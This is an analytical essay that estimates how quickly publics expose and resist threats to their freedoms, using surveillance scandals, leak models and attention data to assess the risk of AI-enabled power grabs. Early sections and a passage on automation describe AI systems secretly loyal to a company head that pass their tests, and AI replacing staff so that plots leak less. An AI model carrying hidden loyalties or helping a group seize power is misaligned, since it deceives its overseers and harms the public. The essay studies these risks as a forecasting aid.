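# How Fast Publics Notice and Resist New Threats to Their Freedoms

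## What has to be estimated

The reaction time of a public is the time from the start of a threat to its freedoms until its opposition defeats that threat. It now matters to people who assess the risk of an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group, whether or not it already holds office, tries to use advanced AI to take or entrench illegitimate control of a state. A public that reacts within weeks could stop many such attempts, but if it needs years, its votes and strikes may no longer have any effect. No AI-enabled power grab has been completed, so the evidence has to come from other events, such as surveillance scandals, mass protests and campaigns against government algorithms.

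### The three risk factors

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, almost none of them in mature democracies. These figures come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that most states are protected because even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. They name three risk factors that would weaken this protection.

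One threat is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and civil servants, and their makers train them to obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone's consent. A head of state who formally commands the armed forces has a reasonable argument for demanding such obedience. Automating part of the army could be enough, since coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

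Another is secret loyalty, in which a system passes its tests and seems to serve its official users but furthers someone else's interests. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do the company's research to build this loyalty into their successors. Those would pass it on until secretly loyal systems were running in ministries and weapons.

Another factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few executives or officials might have abilities in weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. A system that thought ten times as fast as a human and worked 24 hours a day would do about 30 eight-hour days of human thinking every day, so a lead of a few months could be enormous. All three factors depended on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the report appeared in April 2025.

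### Why reaction time matters to the risk

Analysts do put numbers on this danger. Davidson gave estimates for the next 5 and the next 30 years on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, for example. Any such number contains an assumption about the public, whether or not the analyst spells it out. The chance of a successful power grab is a product:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(institutions fail, given an attempt) × P(public too late, given both)

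Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance of an attempt and a 50 percent chance that courts, legislators, officers and company staff fail to stop it. The risk is 1 percent if the public then responds too late one time in five, and 4 percent if it responds too late four times in five. Two analysts who agree on everything technical could therefore differ fourfold in their estimates of the risk because they disagree about how quickly the public would respond.

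In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that also researches global risks, Hadshar suggested that narrower groups such as journalists and judges are probably more important checks than the public. But journalists do much of their checking by informing the public, so the last term of the product still matters.

Early resistance can also stop a coup from taking hold. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Davidson explains how, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the army is behind them and wait. Each officer who hears no objection concludes that the others have accepted the new rulers, and accepts them too. An objection in the first hours can keep officers from drawing that conclusion, but by a month later soldiers and officials have already settled on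 who is in charge.

Some analysts expect publics to be too slow. Hadshar says a majority might fail to stop something it does not want mainly because events are sudden and people are confused about them. Others point to very fast uprisings, such as those in Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office, as Feldstein and Joshi (2026) recount in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*.

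### The intervals

It is safer to measure the public's response time from the first step that gives a group unusual control than from the day someone decides to seize power. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, as Forethought points out, and many of those who might seize power would be opportunists who act only when they already have the means.

The exposure lag runs from the start of a hidden programme or plan to its public disclosure. It varies widely between the risk factors. Davidson imagines a company that trains a secretly loyal model and escapes notice for five years, until somebody invents a better test and runs it on a stored copy. A president's demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief is public from the start, so its exposure lag is zero.

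Disclosure opens the attention window, the period when public interest in the threat stays above its earlier level. The window acts more as a deadline than a delay, because organisers who have not brought people together before it closes will probably need a new revelation to start again.

People also have to judge whether what they have learned is a threat, and whether to oppose it if it comes from their own side. Gradual takeovers make this hard. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian, but Davidson finds it difficult to say when democracy ended. Venezuelans never faced a single day on which they had to decide. Hadshar describes a future version in which voters who live on state payments vote based on the size of those payments and ignore checks on power.

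The mobilisation lag is the time from a publicly known act to large-scale collective action against it. This lag includes the time people take to judge the act, so an estimate should not add that time again.

The last quantity to estimate is the reversal lag, the time from large-scale public pressure to the withdrawal or defeat of the act. Its length depends partly on how people resist. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between states, companies, people and AI, lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, jury nullification (a jury's refusal to convict under a law it rejects) and public opinion among the checks on the state. A general strike can do damage within days, while voters have to wait for an election. In Ghana, according to Davidson, military rulers gave way to a more democratic government after discontent had spread through many parts of society, because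 they could not run the country without the people in them.

Written as a sum, with E for the exposure lag, M for the mobilisation lag and R for the reversal lag, the public's total reaction time is

T = E + M + R

The public succeeds if T is shorter than K, the time from the same starting date to entrenchment, after which public opposition can no longer undo the change. Suppose a programme stays hidden for 18 months, mass protest follows 2 months after disclosure, and the government gives in 4 months later, so T is 24 months. The public succeeds if entrenchment comes at month 30 but fails if it comes at month 22, two months after mass protest began. M must also fit inside the attention window. In this example, if interest fades a month after disclosure, mass protest may never happen.

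K is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Strikes and uprisings have worked because rulers needed labour and soldiers. Once AI does all the economic and military work, as Hadshar writes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force that could compel a government. Entrenchment can therefore come after the formal seizure of power, if the new rulers still depend on human soldiers for a while, or before it, if secretly loyal systems already control the weapons. In the second case, the point may have passed before anyone outside the group knows there is something to oppose. Even the fastest protest would not help then, but a shorter exposure lag would. Audits and protection for whistleblowers, both among Forethought's recommendations, can shorten that lag.

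K could vary enormously. Venezuela's decline took years, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts the existing political and military authorities. Such a coup could leave the public almost no time to respond.

### Why agreement does not produce action

A public can know about a threat, understand it, oppose it almost unanimously and still do nothing. The classic explanation is the collective action problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked how far people who share an interest find it worth their own while to help pursue it.

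Suppose 1,000 citizens would all gain if a surveillance programme ended. Each person who joins the campaign against it weakens the programme a little, which is worth 5 cents to every citizen, including those who stay at home. Joining costs $10 in lost wages and risk. If all 1,000 join, each gains $50 and, after the $10 cost, ends up $40 better off.

A citizen who expects the other 999 to join gains $49.95 by staying home, compared with $40 after costs by joining. A citizen who expects nobody else to join would spend $10 to get back 5 cents. Staying home is better by $9.95 in both cases, and in every case between them. If all 1,000 reason this way, nobody joins and each forgoes $40. Economists call it free riding when people enjoy a shared benefit and leave the cost to others.

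Part of the group could still benefit by acting without the rest. With 300 members, the campaign brings every citizen $15, so each member keeps $5 after costs, while the 700 others keep the full $15. The members may resent this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why they have little recourse. In a two-person exchange, either person can refuse to deal with a cheat, but the 300 cannot stop campaigning without giving up their own $5.

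This arithmetic leaves out that a small protest often achieves nothing while a large one achieves a great deal. Suppose the government yields only if at least 300 people turn out, and yielding is worth $50 to each person. One person's $10 then makes a difference only if exactly 299 others come. The $10 is worth spending only if the chance of that is above one in five, and in a country of millions the chance is tiny.

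People do protest, so this narrow self-interest cannot be their only motive. A sense of fairness, for instance, leads some people to contribute when they could leave it to others. But the example shows why a poll in which 80 percent oppose a measure does not predict turnout. The mobilisation lag depends on how long something takes to overcome the temptation to wait, which may have little to do with how many people object.

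### Overlap, failure and spread

In any one historical case the three lags add up exactly, because each begins where the one before it ends. But forecasters usually take each lag from a different case, and the sum can be too long if the lags overlap. If full disclosure takes 12 months and organising a mass protest takes 4, the sum is 16 months. But if rumours start the organising in month 8, the protest happens in month 12. Overlap is more likely in gradual takeovers, because people who came together against one measure are already in touch when the next one arrives.

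A more serious difficulty is that a stage may never happen. Some secrets are never disclosed, some scandals lead to no action, and some governments outlast the largest demonstrations. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president installs loyal AI throughout the executive branch despite a media outcry and resignations by officials, and the courts let it stand. Such a case has no reversal lag to measure. Leaving it out of the average makes the public look faster than it is, but including it makes the average infinite. Each stage therefore needs two estimates, the chance that it happens given that the earlier ones did, and the time it takes if it does. If disclosure, a judgement against the act, mobilisation and reversal each have an 80 percent chance, all four happen only 41 percent of the time, even with no time limit. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* argues that voters, the media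 and civil society will fight hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on. That is a reason to raise the estimated chances of the later stages, but not the chance of disclosure.

Even where every stage does happen, the average time can mislead. Two publics might both take 14 months on average, one because it always takes exactly 14 and the other because it takes 4 months half the time and 24 months the other half. If entrenchment comes at month 12, the first public always loses, and if it comes at month 16, the first always wins. The second wins half the time in either case. The analyst therefore can't predict the outcome from the average without also knowing how the times are spread around the deadline.

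The deadline is also uncertain, and the people behind a power grab have some control over it. If they can choose between several routes, they will tend to choose one where the public reacts slowly or where they can entrench themselves early. Most past scandals were not designed to succeed before the public could react, so the average speed of reaction to them is probably too optimistic a guide.

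## Estimating how long a secret programme stays hidden

Secret surveillance programmes are the best guide to the length of the exposure lag, because governments hid them from the people being watched, and inquiries and leaks later showed roughly when the programmes began.

The public often learns of a secret programme first from an allegation that officials can deny, and later from documents that prove it. The table gives both dates when they are more than a year apart. NSA stands for the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government.

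| Programme | Start | Disclosure | Exposure lag | Who disclosed it | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK: the NSA and its forerunners copied international telegrams (US) | August 1945 | August 1975 | 30 years | *The New York Times*, from a leak during a Senate inquiry | Telegraph companies' lawyers called it illegal in 1945 |
| COINTELPRO: the FBI disrupted domestic political groups (US) | August 1956 | March 1971; records in December 1973 | 14 years 7 months; 17 years 4 months | Burglars, then a reporter who sued for records | The FBI told some senior officials about parts of it, and none asked for more |
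| IB: a secret military agency watched the political left (Sweden) | 1965 | May 1973 | About 8 years | Two journalists, with help from a former employee | – |
| Warrantless wiretapping: the NSA intercepted Americans' international calls (US) | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years 2 months | *The New York Times*, from officials | The newspaper had the story in 2004 and held it |
| Bulk telephone records: the NSA collected data on domestic calls (US) | October 2001 | May 2006; court order in June 2013 | 4 years 7 months; 11 years 8 months | *USA Today*, then the NSA contractor Edward Snowden | The 2006 report, which two phone companies disputed |
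| PRISM: the NSA collected data from internet companies (US) | September 2007 | June 2013 | 5 years 9 months | Snowden, through two newspapers | Insiders had described related NSA programmes since 2006 |
| Bulk phone data held by MI5, the domestic security service (UK) | 2005 | November 2015 | About 10 years | The home secretary, in Parliament | The law that allowed secret orders had been public since 1984 |
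| Cloud storage of Palestinians' phone calls by military intelligence (Israel) | 2022 | August 2025 | About 3 years | *The Guardian* and two partner outlets, from insiders and leaked files | Microsoft staff had protested against the company's military contracts |

The median lag is about 7 years to the first disclosure and about 9 years to documentary proof. These estimates are rough because they rest on only eight cases, and the cases are not all independent. Snowden's documents on phone records and on PRISM appeared on consecutive days, so if he had not leaked them, the lags for both programmes would have been longer.

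### How COINTELPRO and SHAMROCK came out

COINTELPRO was a set of covert FBI programmes against domestic groups, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, and civil rights and antiwar organisations. The FBI approved 2,370 actions. For example, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and spread false claims that members of a group were police informers. These details come from *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies. The start date is approximate, since FBI offices had used similar tactics for years before headquarters made them a formal programme in August 1956.

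On 8 March 1971 burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and the files soon reached the press. Some carried the heading "COINTELPRO", a word unknown outside the Bureau. The FBI formally ended the programmes seven weeks after the burglary, but the public still did not know what the word meant. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, noticed it on one of the stolen documents in March 1972 and asked the Justice Department for the records. It refused for nearly a year, so he sued, and he obtained the first four pages in December 1973. By then the strong early reaction to the burglary had slowed, the journalist Seth Rosenfeld recalled at an event covered by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

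Several people outside the FBI could have acted much earlier. In letters and briefings, the FBI told various attorneys general, members of a House subcommittee and, in 1958, the Cabinet about some of this activity. It left out the most harmful techniques, and the Church Committee found no record that any of these officials asked to know more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and another said that he could not have stopped it anyway. An analyst who counts the people who know a secret should therefore not assume that each of them is a likely whistleblower.

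SHAMROCK lasted twice as long. Three telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to Army intelligence and later to the NSA. In the programme's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies went ahead against their lawyers' advice after asking the attorney general to protect them from lawsuits. According to a later Army memo, each company had let only two or three people know about the programme.

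Even Senate investigators could not find the programme at first. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, one of the committee's lawyers, recalls that he and a colleague tracked down retired NSA employees, who knew nothing of any surveillance of Americans. In May 1975 the committee received about 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of past abuses, which included a reference to a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA left Snider's questions unanswered for weeks and then offered to brief only two senators. On 8 August *The New York Times* published a leak about the eavesdropping, and the NSA agreed to talk to Snider that month. Senator Church read the full account into the public record on 6 November, over President Ford's objections.

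The investigators had their jobs because of an earlier disclosure. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA was spying on antwar activists, and a month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the committee, the civil liberties lawyer Kia Hamadanchy told Congress in *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy* (2026). Secrets tend to come out in clusters because one disclosure can start an investigation that finds others. An analyst should shorten the expected exposure lag when a related scandal is already under investigation, and lengthen it when there is no such investigation.

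The threat of exposure can also end a programme before the public has heard of it. The Church Committee found that many abusive domestic intelligence operations stopped only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, the same month the committee received its clue, although an NSA official told Snider that the real reason was that the telegrams produced so little.

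### Grimes's leak model

Another way to estimate the lag is to start from the number of people who know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a formula for this. He wanted to show that a plot as large as a faked Moon landing would have come out long ago. The formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that the secret has leaked by time t, measured in years from the start. N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

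If each of N people has probability p of leaking the secret in a year, all of them keep it for the year with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one leaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last probability as a yearly leak rate. If leaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of having none in t years is exp(−t × rate), and L, the chance of at least one, is 1 − exp(−t × rate).

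To estimate p, he took three scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM he used 6 years and 30,000 people, the entire staff of the NSA. A 50 percent chance after 6 years requires a yearly rate of 0.116, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 6. With 30,000 people, that makes p about 4.09 in a million.

The FBI forensics scandal gave an estimate of p 60 times the PRISM one. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, spent years warning his superiors about unsound evidence before he exposed it in 1998. Grimes used 500 people and 6 years, which makes p about 245 in a million. His remaining case was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. He used 6,700 people and 25 years for that case and got 4.20 in a million.

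Suppose a plot to build a secretly loyal AI system needs 50 people. At the higher p, the yearly leak rate is 1 − (1 − 0.000245)^50, or about 0.0122. The median time to a leak is 0.693 divided by that rate, or about 57 years. At the lower p, the rate is 0.000204 and the median is about 3,390 years. The same calculation for larger groups gives the following results.

| People who know | Median time to a leak, higher p | Chance of a leak within 2 years, higher p | Median time to a leak, lower p | Chance of a leak within 2 years, lower p |
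|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 years | 2.4% | 3,390 years | 0.04% |
| 500 | 6 years | 21% | 339 years | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 1 year | 76% | 34 years | 4% |

If AI replaces most of the people a plot needs, the plot is less likely to leak. At the higher p, a plot that needs 5,000 engineers, officials and soldiers has a 76 percent chance of leaking within two years. If it needs only 50, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. Intelligence agencies noticed this advantage of smaller staffs long ago. Snowden had worked as a system administrator, and two months after his disclosures the NSA's director announced a plan to cut about 90 percent of the agency's system administrators and automate their work.

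Automation protects a secret only from people who have not yet learned it, because employees who lose their jobs to AI still remember what they saw. An AI system that helps with the plot could also expose it by alerting someone or leaving logs. But copies of one system would probably behave alike, so a thousand copies would not provide a thousand independent chances of a leak.

### What is wrong with the model

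Grimes took his cases only from secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden. Leaving those out can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose governments start 100 programmes, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposure every year. After ten years about 10 of them have come out, on average about 5 years after they began. Someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that secrets last about 5 years, when the true median is about 69 years.

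That bias makes p too high, but the guesses about staff numbers lower it. Far fewer than 30,000 people can have known about PRISM, as Grimes accepts. He used the whole staff to make his estimate of p as low as possible. If only 1,000 knew, p rises to about 1.2 in ten thousand, half the FBI figure. An agency's staff can far outnumber the people involved in its secret. In SHAMROCK, for example, only one manager at a time had continuing responsibility for the programme. The 3,390-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a small plot will stay hidden.

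Even if the number of insiders were known, a single case could not determine the rate precisely. One exposure after six years is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true median time to exposure of anywhere from about 1 year to 160 years.

Grimes also assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said in 2006 that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns. None of this made the spying an accepted fact. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Similarly, nothing happened when a group that included a health service employee sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two major newspapers. If only one leak in four convinces anyone, the 57-year median for 50 insiders becomes about 230 years.

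Discovery by outsiders has the opposite effect, shortening the time a plot stays secret, and Grimes leaves it out. The burglars who exposed COINTELPRO did not work for the FBI. An analyst can account for outsiders by adding a yearly discovery rate, q, to the leak rate. With an invented q of 0.05, the median for the 50-person plot falls from 57 years to 11 at the higher p, and from 3,390 years to 14 at the lower. The 60-fold disagreement about p then hardly matters. For a plot with few human members, it is more useful to ask who could discover it from outside and how often they look. Testing AI models for secret loyalties would raise q, for example, while a company that let nobody else examine its models would keep it low.

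The leak rate is also wrong. It is set to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is a probability and so can never exceed one per year, however many people know. Even if every member were certain to talk within a year, the formula would give the secret a 37 percent chance of surviving that year. It also cannot produce a median survival time below about eight months for a plot of any size. Using −N × ln(1 − p) as the rate removes this limit. For 50 people at the higher p, the correction shortens the median by only about four months, so the error matters mainly for forecasts about large plots.

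Three days after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by the pseudonymous reader nmrqip (2016), pointed out a different mathematical error. Grimes had also modelled plots whose membership shrinks over time, but he put the changing number of members into a formula that works only when the rate of leaks is constant. For 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, his calculated chance that the secret had already leaked rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell. This chance cannot fall, because a leaked secret cannot become secret again.

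Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

where N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. The integral adds up the leak rate over the whole period, so L can never fall. In the example, it now climbs towards about 30 percent. Results for a constant number of people, such as the 50 above, stay the same.

Other readers objected to the data. Martin Robbins wrote in the same discussion that nobody could draw a general value of p from three cases when the value for one was over 50 times the others, and Richard Tol thought three observations were too few for any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that there had been no estimates before. Robbins and Tol have the stronger argument if the aim is to forecast how many years a plot will stay secret. The model is still useful for comparing plots, since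 under any value of p, a small plot with a tenth as many insiders is expected to stay secret about ten times as long.

### Do secrets now last less long?

Peter Swire, who served on the group that reviewed US surveillance after the Snowden leaks, thinks governments are losing their secrets sooner. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), he argues that US classification rules were written when governments expected to keep secrets for decades, but that many secrets now come out within years.

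One of his reasons is technology. Daniel Ellsberg needed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials could pressure editors, as they did when the *Times* delayed its wiretapping story. A leaker today can put files online without an editor. Outsiders can also piece secrets together from scattered data, as amateur astronomers do to track spy satellites.

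Swire also points out that agencies have come to depend on contractors and technologists who feel less loyalty to them than lifelong employees did. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that over 90 percent of its staff would.

His last reason is that agencies now spy differently. During the Cold War, they mostly listened from outside to the Soviets' separate networks, with help from a few trusted phone companies. Now their targets use the same devices as everyone else, which gives insiders a stronger reason to object. Agencies also break into systems whose owners may detect the intrusion, and they need data from young companies that aren't used to keeping government secrets.

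The table seems to support him. The two American programmes that began before 1960 became public after about 15 and 30 years, and the three that began after 2000 reached the press within 4 to 6 years. But the table cannot yet include a programme that began in 2001 and stays hidden as long as SHAMROCK did, because the public will not hear of it until 2031. The other cases fit the trend less well. Sweden's IB became public after about eight years, long before the web, while MI5 kept its phone data secret for about ten years in the internet age, until the government chose to reveal it.

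Recent disclosures also look fast, but the three cases here all began after 2021, so none could have had a long lag. Israel's store of phone calls became public after about three years. In 2025 reporters revealed that police in New Orleans had secretly used live facial recognition for about two years, and exposed a face-scanning app within months of US immigration agents first using it. Details of much older programmes are still emerging. The congressional hearing at which Hamadanchy testified in January 2026 was about newly declassified records on Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968.

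A fair test would compare, for each decade, the share of new secret programmes that became public within, say, five years. Nobody outside the agencies can run this test, because they don't know how many programmes there were. Swire's reasons justify expecting a power grab to be exposed sooner if it depends on many technicians or outside companies, but not if a few executives use AI systems to do the technicians' work.

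## Estimating how long public attention lasts

Public interest in a newly disclosed threat can fade within weeks, even while the press keeps reporting on it. The best guides to how long attention lasts are a 1972 theory of how interest in a problem rises and falls, and measurements of what people read and searched for online after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013.

### The issue-attention cycle

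The economist Anthony Downs set out the theory in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He thought that public interest in most important domestic problems in the United States went through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most people pay it no attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the city riots of the 1960s, alarm the public. People also expect a quick solution.
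3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and that some groups would have to give up advantages.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached its stage of alarmed discovery.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally returns.

Downs expected interest to fade this way when a problem had three traits: most people did not suffer from it (in his examples, usually under 15 percent of the population did), the suffering came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem was not exciting, or no longer was. Secret surveillance fits fairly well, since few people can point to any harm it has done them and many believe it keeps them safe. Downs thought interest in pollution would fade more slowly,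 because it was visible and threatened almost everyone.

The effects of public attention can outlast it. Downs argued that the agencies, laws and programmes governments create while people are paying attention almost always survive and often keep having some effect. A short period of attention could therefore be enough if the public's allies use it to set up something permanent.

Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for this pattern in the US government. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, as Downs would have predicted. They also compared the peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's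 most important problem. In 7 of 12 areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in 4 it peaked in the decade after.

The 66 percent figure is shaky. For areas that peaked in the 1940s, the only earlier data covered 1933 to 1939. Education, one of the five areas, peaked in the 1970s by the paper's own counts, shortly before the data end. Counts by decade also cannot distinguish a month of public interest from several years of it. So the paper gives some support to Downs's claim about institutions, but no evidence of how long public attention lasts.

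Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in a handbook chapter on Downs's article, report critics' objections that his theory has too many stages, that it ignores how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, and that it neglects how attention can be sustained. The last two objections matter most to a forecaster. If a related scandal or an active campaign can keep attention on an issue, then how long that attention lasts depends on other events and on who is organised, as well as on the issue itself.

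### What people looked up after Snowden

New documents appeared regularly for weeks after the first reports on the NSA's PRISM programme. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used these revelations as a natural experiment, comparing people's behaviour in the three weeks before 6 June 2013 with their behaviour over the next 30 weeks. The search data covered all US English-language users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The data on web page visits in general came from a worldwide sample of people who had agreed to share their browsing history.

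| What people did | Largest early rise | When the rise ended |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for "PRISM" | 0.01 percentage points of users | After the first week |
| Read Wikipedia's article on privacy | 23% | By the second week |
| Read Wikipedia's article on surveillance | 75% | By the fifth week |
| Visited web pages about surveillance | 250% | By the fifth week |
| Visited web pages about PRISM | 95% | After the sixth week |
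| Used Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing | Up to 10%, in weeks three to five | By the sixth week |
| Visited web pages about Snowden | About 100-fold | Still higher at the end of the study |

Interest in surveillance therefore lasted about four weeks by the measures most closely tied to the subject. Interest in Snowden lasted much longer, but Preibusch suspects that the later interest had little to do with privacy. Few people did anything to protect themselves. Tor gained at most about 15,000 extra American users.

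Some other news drew more interest. When Prince George was born on 22 July, more than 2 percent of users searched for the royal baby at the peak, while neither "NSA" nor "Snowden" ever exceeded about 0.4 percent. Searches for "privacy" were highest in weeks 19 and 28, when the press reported that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. This is consistent with Downs's account, since those changes affected services that people used every day.

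The press stayed interested for longer. More new web pages mentioned Snowden and surveillance in the sixth week than in the first, and Preibusch found no downward trend over the 30 weeks. An analyst who measured attention by counting articles would therefore have estimated that it lasted more than half a year.

The four-week figure may understate how long public interest lasted. By the fifth week, visits to surveillance pages no longer differed significantly from the baseline, but a small rise could have gone undetected. People who had read about the programme once may not have needed to read about it again. Visits to Microsoft's privacy policy were an exception and stayed above the baseline for all 30 weeks, though Preibusch could not rule out a seasonal effect. Fear of surveillance may also have kept some people who were still interested from looking the subject up.

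### Why disapproval lasted longer

Public opinion continued to shift after people had, by most of Preibusch's measures, stopped looking the subject up. In mid-June 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of Americans thought the leak served the public interest and 44 percent thought it harmed the public interest. In July, 50 percent approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, only 40 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved.

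The January poll also shows how little attention people were paying. President Obama had just announced changes to the NSA's programmes in a televised speech, but half of those polled had heard nothing about his proposals, and only 8 percent had heard a lot.

Some people did change what they read. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found that Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few percent after June 2013. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views of these articles had been rising, but they dropped by about 20 percent and then kept declining until the data ended in August 2014. Other events may have contributed, since fewer people look up terrorist groups when those groups are out of the news. If fear of surveillance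 did cause the decline, its effect lasted over a year, much longer than the rise in reading about surveillance.

These findings are compatible because weekly searches reflect current interest, while an opinion can last after people stop thinking about its subject. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 read about a surveillance programme in June and 10 of them turn against it. In July nobody reads about it, but the town still has 10 more opponents than in May. If neighbours persuade a few others over the autumn, opposition will grow without any rise in searches.

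A poll taken six months after a disclosure measures how many people object when asked. Very few of them may still be looking for a way to act, so analysts should not treat the poll as evidence that public attention has lasted. They also should not treat a drop in searches as evidence of consent. The opponents are still there, and a new event might get their attention faster than if they had never heard of the issue.

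### From disclosure to the USA Freedom Act

Americans never mobilised on a large scale against the NSA. The main rally in Washington, in October 2013, drew a few thousand people. The government nevertheless ended its bulk collection of phone records two and a half years after Snowden exposed it.

| Date | Event | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sues | 6 days |
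| July 2013 | The House votes 217 to 205 against cutting off the programme's funding | 7 weeks |
| December 2013 | Eight internet companies call for limits on surveillance; a federal judge finds the programme probably unconstitutional | 6 months |
| January 2014 | Obama announces that the NSA will need a court's approval to search the records; a federal oversight board calls the programme illegal | 7 months |
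| November 2014 | A reform bill falls two votes short of the 60 it needs in the Senate | 17 months |
| May 2015 | A federal appeals court rules that Congress never authorised the programme | 23 months |
| June 2015 | Congress passes the USA Freedom Act and Obama signs it | 24 months |
| November 2015 | The NSA stops collecting the records in bulk | 30 months |

The courts could act because the leak gave them evidence. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages. Snowden's first published document was an order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records. The ACLU was a customer, so the judges no longer had to guess whether the programme affected the plaintiffs.

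Companies had a commercial reason to keep resisting surveillance after the public lost interest, because foreign customers might leave if they thought American services were open to the NSA. They lobbied Congress, and Google and Yahoo also encrypted the links between their data centres after reports that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping them. Such encryption can block some kinds of surveillance within months, without a vote in Congress.

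Organised groups had a date to work towards, because the government based the phone programme on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which would expire on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it. In November 2014, senators who wanted to keep the programme could block reform without losing it. By the following May, blocking every bill would have ended the government's powers under Section 215, and the section did lapse briefly before the Senate passed reform. Without the expiry date, the appeals court's ruling might still have ended the programme, but probably later.

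This route does not fit the sum of lags very well, because it had no mobilisation lag. An analyst should estimate it separately, at roughly two to two and a half years from documentary proof to reversal. The phone records programme had already been secret for almost 12 years before that proof, so it ran for about 14 years in all.

### What the reforms left in place

Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular target. The NSA still received more than 500 million call records in 2017, under orders that named 40 targets. It gave up this smaller programme in 2019 after repeated technical errors, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

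Some governments responded to the scandal by writing the disclosed powers into law. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 added safeguards but gave the intelligence agencies explicit authority for several kinds of bulk collection. An analyst who counts every new law as a reversal would therefore mistake the Act for a withdrawal of powers that it authorized.

PRISM survived the reforms of 2015. It rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies. The government reported about 89,000 targets in 2013. By 2025 there were 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. However, the number of such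 searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

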